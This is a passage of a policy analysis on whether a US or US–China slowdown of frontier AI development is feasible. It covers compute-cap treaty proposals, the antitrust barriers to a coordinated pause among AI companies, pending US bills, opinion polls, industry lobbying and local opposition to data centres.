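Whether the United States could slow down alone depends on how long the slowdown needs to last. A few months would fit within its lead, but the many years that Lifland considers necessary would require an agreement with China.

One of the two plans he gives as examples is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². By Epoch AI's estimates, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations in 2023, and training DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ in 2025. No new model could be trained with as much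 compute as either, though people could keep using existing models.

The draft relies on tracking chips. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about half a million dollars in total, would have to keep them in a registered data centre. Inspectors could start from TSMC's sales records and check that each chip had arrived where its owner said. They would then monitor what the chips were doing. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden data centres, and whistleblowers could report them.

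Chinese companies' present methods show what such a system might miss. A register that covered only data-centre chips would miss a million gaming cards, and a company could rent chips in a country that hadn't joined. Chinese factories will make more of the country's chips, which foreign inspectors would find harder to count than exports from Taiwan, so a register would be easier to set up now than in ten years.

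Algorithms are a harder problem, because if researchers keep finding more efficient methods, a permitted training run could eventually produce a forbidden model. The draft would therefore ban some research too, but a few people with a small number of chips can do research almost anywhere. The drafters admit that their plan might stop working if methods changed, and that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

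China might have more reason to sign an agreement to stop AI development than Americans expect. A country that is behind gives up less by stopping, and an agreement removes the danger that its rival will win. But China would have to accept staying behind, and the United States would have to let inspectors into the data centres that hold its most valuable secrets.

### What the two governments have agreed

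In September 2026 Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November. Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what anyone may build. Trump said after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that a country in the lead shouldn't open up its work to the other side.

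Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. The official Chinese account is broader. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Those words are consistent with an agreement to slow down, but they don't commit China to one.

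China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation to govern AI, which could be based in Shanghai. Xi Jinping promoted it at the 2025 Apec summit as a way to make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The United States has rejected attempts to regulate AI through international bodies.

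Chinese officials object to much of what Americans do to preserve their lead in AI. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November rule on remote access to chips. When American officials complained about distillation in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

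Many Chinese commentators also distrust the American calls for a slowdown. Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* presents both sides of the American debate as ways to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, says in the article that the AI companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Global Times is a Communist Party newspaper with reasons to print that view, but Amodei's September essay did ask for both a slower pace and tighter controls on China. American negotiators would have to explain why China should trust an offer of joint restraint from a country that is trying to widen its lead.

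## Whether law, politics and public opinion would allow a slowdown

An American offer of joint restraint would mean little to China if the United States couldn't restrain its own companies. The companies could agree among themselves to slow down, but competition law makes that risky. The government could also order them to slow down, which the president opposed in December 2026.

### Why an agreement between rivals may be illegal

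The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American competition law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, whatever their justification. Agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se too. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that a coordinated pause looks like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

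The antitrust risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Felstead reviews the versions that Alaga and Schuett proposed. If each developer decides for itself to stop, there is little risk because there is no agreement. A signed agreement carries the most risk. Hiring a common auditor falls in between, since each company would have its own contract but one company's failed test would still halt another's work. Firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause hold, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove a conspiracy. Competition law therefore discourages the terms that make rivals comply in the game-theory models.

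Safety may not be a good defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI developers, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from them. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who can sue regardless of the federal government's position.

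By 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, a plaintiff had filed the first lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow AI, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The delays of 2026 look like poor evidence of coordination, because each company decided on its own delay and rivals kept releasing models. The executives' public agreement that everyone should slow down is more useful to a plaintiff.

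*OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on 14 September that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether an industry-wide slowdown would be legal. A day later, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. These positions are compatible because comparing safety practices is much less legally risky than agreeing to build less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* notes that the talks seemed to be about safety practices.

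Amodei wanted the government to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", The Indian Express reported in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a much broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

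Competition lawyers disagree about whether the law would already allow AI companies to agree to slow down. The French article *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, published by Clubic, sets out three views. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run, and that the law protects restrictions that a legitimate joint project needs. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have weakened their legal position by asking for a slowdown, when they could have proposed joint safety protocols that slowed releases as a side effect. Roger Alford, a law professor and former official in the same division, warns that the companies could be accused of quality-fixing, in which competitors agree not to improve their products.

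Lawrence's argument seems fairly strong for a pause to carry out a particular joint task, such as fixing a flaw that every developer's models share. It is weaker for a general speed limit, because the limit would not serve a separate project.

European law is no more lenient. The EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that limit "production, markets, technical development, or investment", which would probably cover an agreement to slow AI development. It exempts agreements that bring progress and share the benefits with consumers, provided that they restrict competition no more than necessary. In 1999 the European Commission used that exemption to let washing-machine makers jointly stop selling their least efficient models. In 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust fumes better than the law required. AI developers would have to persuade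 the Commission that their agreement, like the washing-machine makers', met the conditions for exemption.

### How coordination could become lawful

A law requiring every frontier developer to stop at a certain threshold would remove most of the problem, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

Congress could also reduce the antitrust risk of voluntary agreements. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests amending a law that encourages joint research. For qualifying projects, the law already limits damages to the actual loss and requires courts to apply the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But it excludes agreements that restrict output. The paper proposes a narrow exception for restrictions tied to a specific danger, with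 a time limit and a public review.

The proposal that has advanced furthest, from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, is much smaller. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Before the autumn's dispute began, Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, supported a bill to protect cooperation on security risks. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported the attempt to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill, and a source told Bloomberg that the Banks–Schiff text had been included. That text would let a developer warn its rivals about a dangerous model, but would not let them all agree to stop building similar ones.

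The government could also lead the agreement. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can bring companies together to make voluntary agreements that serve national defence, and companies that follow an approved agreement have a legal defence against antitrust lawsuits. Federal officials used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. The power would suit a slowdown fairly well, because officials would attend the meetings and could keep companies from discussing prices. But Congress has to keep renewing the act, lawyers would have to argue that building less AI helps national defence, and the president would have to want the agreement.

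Agency guidance is the easiest of these to obtain and protects companies the least. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. A company can also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a particular plan. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of unnamed competition experts whether a coordinated slowdown needed special treatment. Most rejected an exemption, but many of those wanted guidance. One cited the "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Guidance wouldn't stop a private plaintiff or a state from suing, so it couldn't have prevented the September lawsuit.

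The officials who would write the guidance distrust the request. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, but in September he said, as a personal opinion, that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption. "That sure sounds like moat digging," he added, meaning an attempt to keep out challengers.

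Antitrust law is an obstacle to a binding agreement between companies to slow down. But it gives a company no reason to refuse to slow down on its own, admit evaluators or support legislation.

### What Washington and the states have done

President Trump has mostly tried to remove rules on AI. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). When Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace in September, Trump dismissed fears of human extinction as "a hoax". Yet his administration had delayed models by OpenAI and Anthropic that summer, so he objects more to a general limit on AI than to government interference with particular models.

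On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it, and it doesn't limit what the companies may build.

State laws also deal mainly with disclosure. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. Neither law limits how fast a developer can train its next model. They could still help a slowdown indirectly by alerting regulators to dangers that call for a response.

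The table shows which of the main measures could slow development. The details of the bills come mostly from *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The details of the charter proposal come from Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main powers | Effect on the pace of development |
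|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed, unenforceable | Internal controls, outside auditor | None directly |
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | Enacted | Published safety plans, incident reports | None directly |
| Banks–Schiff exemption | Reportedly in the defence bill | Information sharing between rivals | None directly |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced, under revision | Audits, incident reports, emergency orders | Could stop a model in an emergency |
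| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Shutdown orders after certain catastrophic incidents | Could stop a system after a disaster |
| National AI Charter Act | Outline only | Company licences, federal approval of high-risk systems | Could delay releases |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Planned | Ban on models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist | Could slow development directly |
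| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced | Pause on advanced development until a new agency exists | Could stop development directly |

The FRONTIER Act has the best claim to broad support. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July, and it would apply only to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Under a president who considered such risks a hoax, the secretary would be unlikely to use this power, and nothing in it sets a normal speed for AI progress.

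Trahan is rewriting the bill to let states keep stricter laws and to add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). These changes are still less than the speed limit Amodei requested. Obernolte hadn't agreed to them by the end of November, so the stronger version may lose its Republican sponsor.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research and to break into secure computer systems. If one such ability were enough to meet the definition, the act would cover models that companies already use. The act's pause would last until Congress and the president had set up a new safety agency. That could take a few months, or it could take years.

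The midterm elections of November 2026 improved the prospects for regulation. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If everyone is present, that is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate. A law that slowed American AI development before January 2029 would therefore need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes to override his veto.

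The states may act sooner, because Democrats also took full control of six more state governments. A large state could in principle set its own limits on training, but companies could move that work elsewhere, and the Justice Department would probably sue.

### What the public and researchers want

Americans tell pollsters that they want AI developers to be careful. The answers depend a good deal on the alternatives in the question.

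| Survey | Sample and date | What people chose or rejected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 3,128 US adults, April to May 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% in favour |
| Future of Life Institute | About 2,000 US adults, autumn 2025 | Don't develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or don't develop it at all | 64% in favour |
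| Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | 475 people, mostly academic researchers, published March 2025 | Halt research aimed at human-level general AI until there is a way to control it fully | 70% against |
| AI Impacts | 2,778 published AI researchers, autumn 2023 | The pace over the next five years that would make them most optimistic for humanity | 35% slower, 27% the current pace, 38% faster |

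When Gallup made people choose between AI safety rules and faster development, a large majority chose the rules and only 9% chose speed. They were supporting rules that might slow AI down, which is different from supporting a slowdown as a goal. Most respondents also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so a politician could honestly cite the survey for or against a slowdown.

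The Future of Life Institute released its poll with its 2025 letter calling for a ban on superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety summarised the result as about two in three adults, a total that combines people who would never build superhuman AI with people who would build it once it was safe. Most AI companies say they belong to the second group, so the public and the companies may disagree mainly about how much proof of safety is enough.

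Small changes in the wording of a poll question can affect how many people support a pause. In April 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development in several ways, and between 58% and 61% supported it. The research group Rethink Priorities asked a similar question that month and found 51% in favour, 25% opposed and 20% neutral. Much of the difference probably came from people with no firm opinion, who will often agree with a proposal unless they have an easy way to say they don't care.

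Researchers are more divided than the public. The statement that 70% of them rejected in 2025 set a very high standard, since even a worried researcher might doubt that anyone will ever "fully" control such a system. The AI Impacts survey used a more neutral question and found slightly more support for going faster than for going slower. Both surveys came before the Hugging Face break-in and the acceleration of 2026, so they may understate how worried researchers are now. The employees' petition can't show what researchers in general think now, because its signatories chose themselves.

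Politicians also want to know how much voters care. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, hardly anyone mentioned AI. This had changed by November 2026, when 56% of voters in an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. But voters can call many things a major factor, so the poll doesn't show that AI outranked prices or health care. It also combined AI with data centres, so it may have counted voters who were angry about electricity bills but had no opinion on recursive self-improvement.

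### Whether industry can block or capture the rules

People who expect the AI industry to prevent a slowdown point to its record. In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have barred developers from releasing models with an unreasonable risk of causing mass harm, after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, had no such ban. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed exempting companies from state rules on frontier model security if they voluntarily let the federal government review their models (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules*, 2025). Two months later its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that he wanted regulation that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

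The industry also spends heavily on elections. A political fund called Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It supports candidates who favour light regulation. But Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026.

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had changed its public position. Altman said on 29 July that he supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026). In September, Lehane called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) and endorsed four California bills, including some OpenAI had previously declined to support. One would create a process for approving independent safety assessors and another would set standards for AI auditors,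 but none of the four would limit the speed of development.

Critics of the leading AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption accuse them of regulatory capture, which means shaping the rules to suit themselves and shut out competitors. David Sacks called the request a pretext for building a cartel. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it "a ruse", but supports holding safety talks under a different structure. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* found similar doubts among members of Congress.

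The charge is more convincing for some rules than for others. The FRONTIER Act would exempt small developers, and OpenAI says it wants national rules to cover only a handful of well-funded laboratories. Such rules would do little to stop a start-up until it approached the frontier. A percentage cap on research compute would be harder on newcomers, because a company with few customers uses nearly all of its compute for research. An established company could meet the cap by counting the chips that serve its customers toward its total. Regulators could avoid this by setting a fixed amount that each company may use instead.

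A rule can be good even if a company supports it out of self-interest. DuPont supported limits on CFCs partly for profit, and the limits helped the ozone layer. The weaker bill that Anthropic privately promoted in Congress is better evidence of self-interest. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that after the bill leaked, one of the company's main lobbyists promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. Amodei wrote in November that a federal law should set minimum standards that states could add to, and that obeying it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these passages with approval.

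The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that AI fits the usual pattern of regulatory capture. According to UA.News's summary, he argues that capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI regulation in public and are largely wary of the industry. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper similarly found that companies usually win on technical questions that voters ignore, but lose influence when the public starts paying attention.

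Recent events mostly support this. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although the industry wanted a single national standard. Connecticut's governor later signed a broad AI bill that the technology companies' trade group had asked him to veto.

After months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Both parties in Congress later pushed for tighter controls, and House leaders of both parties supported adding them to the defence bill.

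Public attention has had much less effect on the president, and the industry can still get much of what it wants from him despite having few friends in Congress. Trump issued his order against state AI laws five months after the Senate's vote. When Nvidia's board tried to part with Huang, Trump lobbied the directors, and they reinstated him.

Public attention also fades, and even a strict law would leave an agency to decide, year after year, what counts as capability research, which models are new and when a developer has done enough. Every affected company will follow those decisions, but few voters will. Tabarrok's argument therefore gives more reason to think that Congress could pass a law against the industry's wishes than that regulators would keep it strict.

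### Data centres as a test

Local campaigns against data centres show that politics can stop well-funded building projects. Between May 2024 and March 2025, local opposition blocked $18 billion worth of data centre projects and delayed another $46 billion, according to the research project Data Center Watch. In November 2026, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

The opponents of data centres had advantages that supporters of an AI slowdown lack. A data centre brings noise, heavy water use and possibly higher electricity bills to nearby residents, while most of the benefits go elsewhere. Residents can also see the site, and a single council vote may be enough to stop the project. The dangers of a training run are still mostly predictions, and they aren't concentrated on the people living nearby.

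But blocking one data centre may do little to slow AI, because the developer can try somewhere else. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre linked to Amazon, and its developer carried on with plans for the same site, which is outside the city limits. Singapore stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022, and many developers built just across the border in Malaysia instead. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, so forty restrictions leave plenty of other places to build. The restrictions can still delay a developer by months, and they would have a greater effect if they spread to the few regions with spare electricity.

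A limit on the country's total compute would have to come from Congress, where data-centre bills have so far dealt mostly with costs and disclosure. One bill would make data centres pay for the energy and infrastructure they need, and another would tie tax benefits to efficiency. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect other customers from the cost of powering data centres. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan after campaigning against local data centres, has also called for a pause in AI development. But most of the laws inspired by his voters' complaints would let companies build as much as they like if they paid their own electricity bills.
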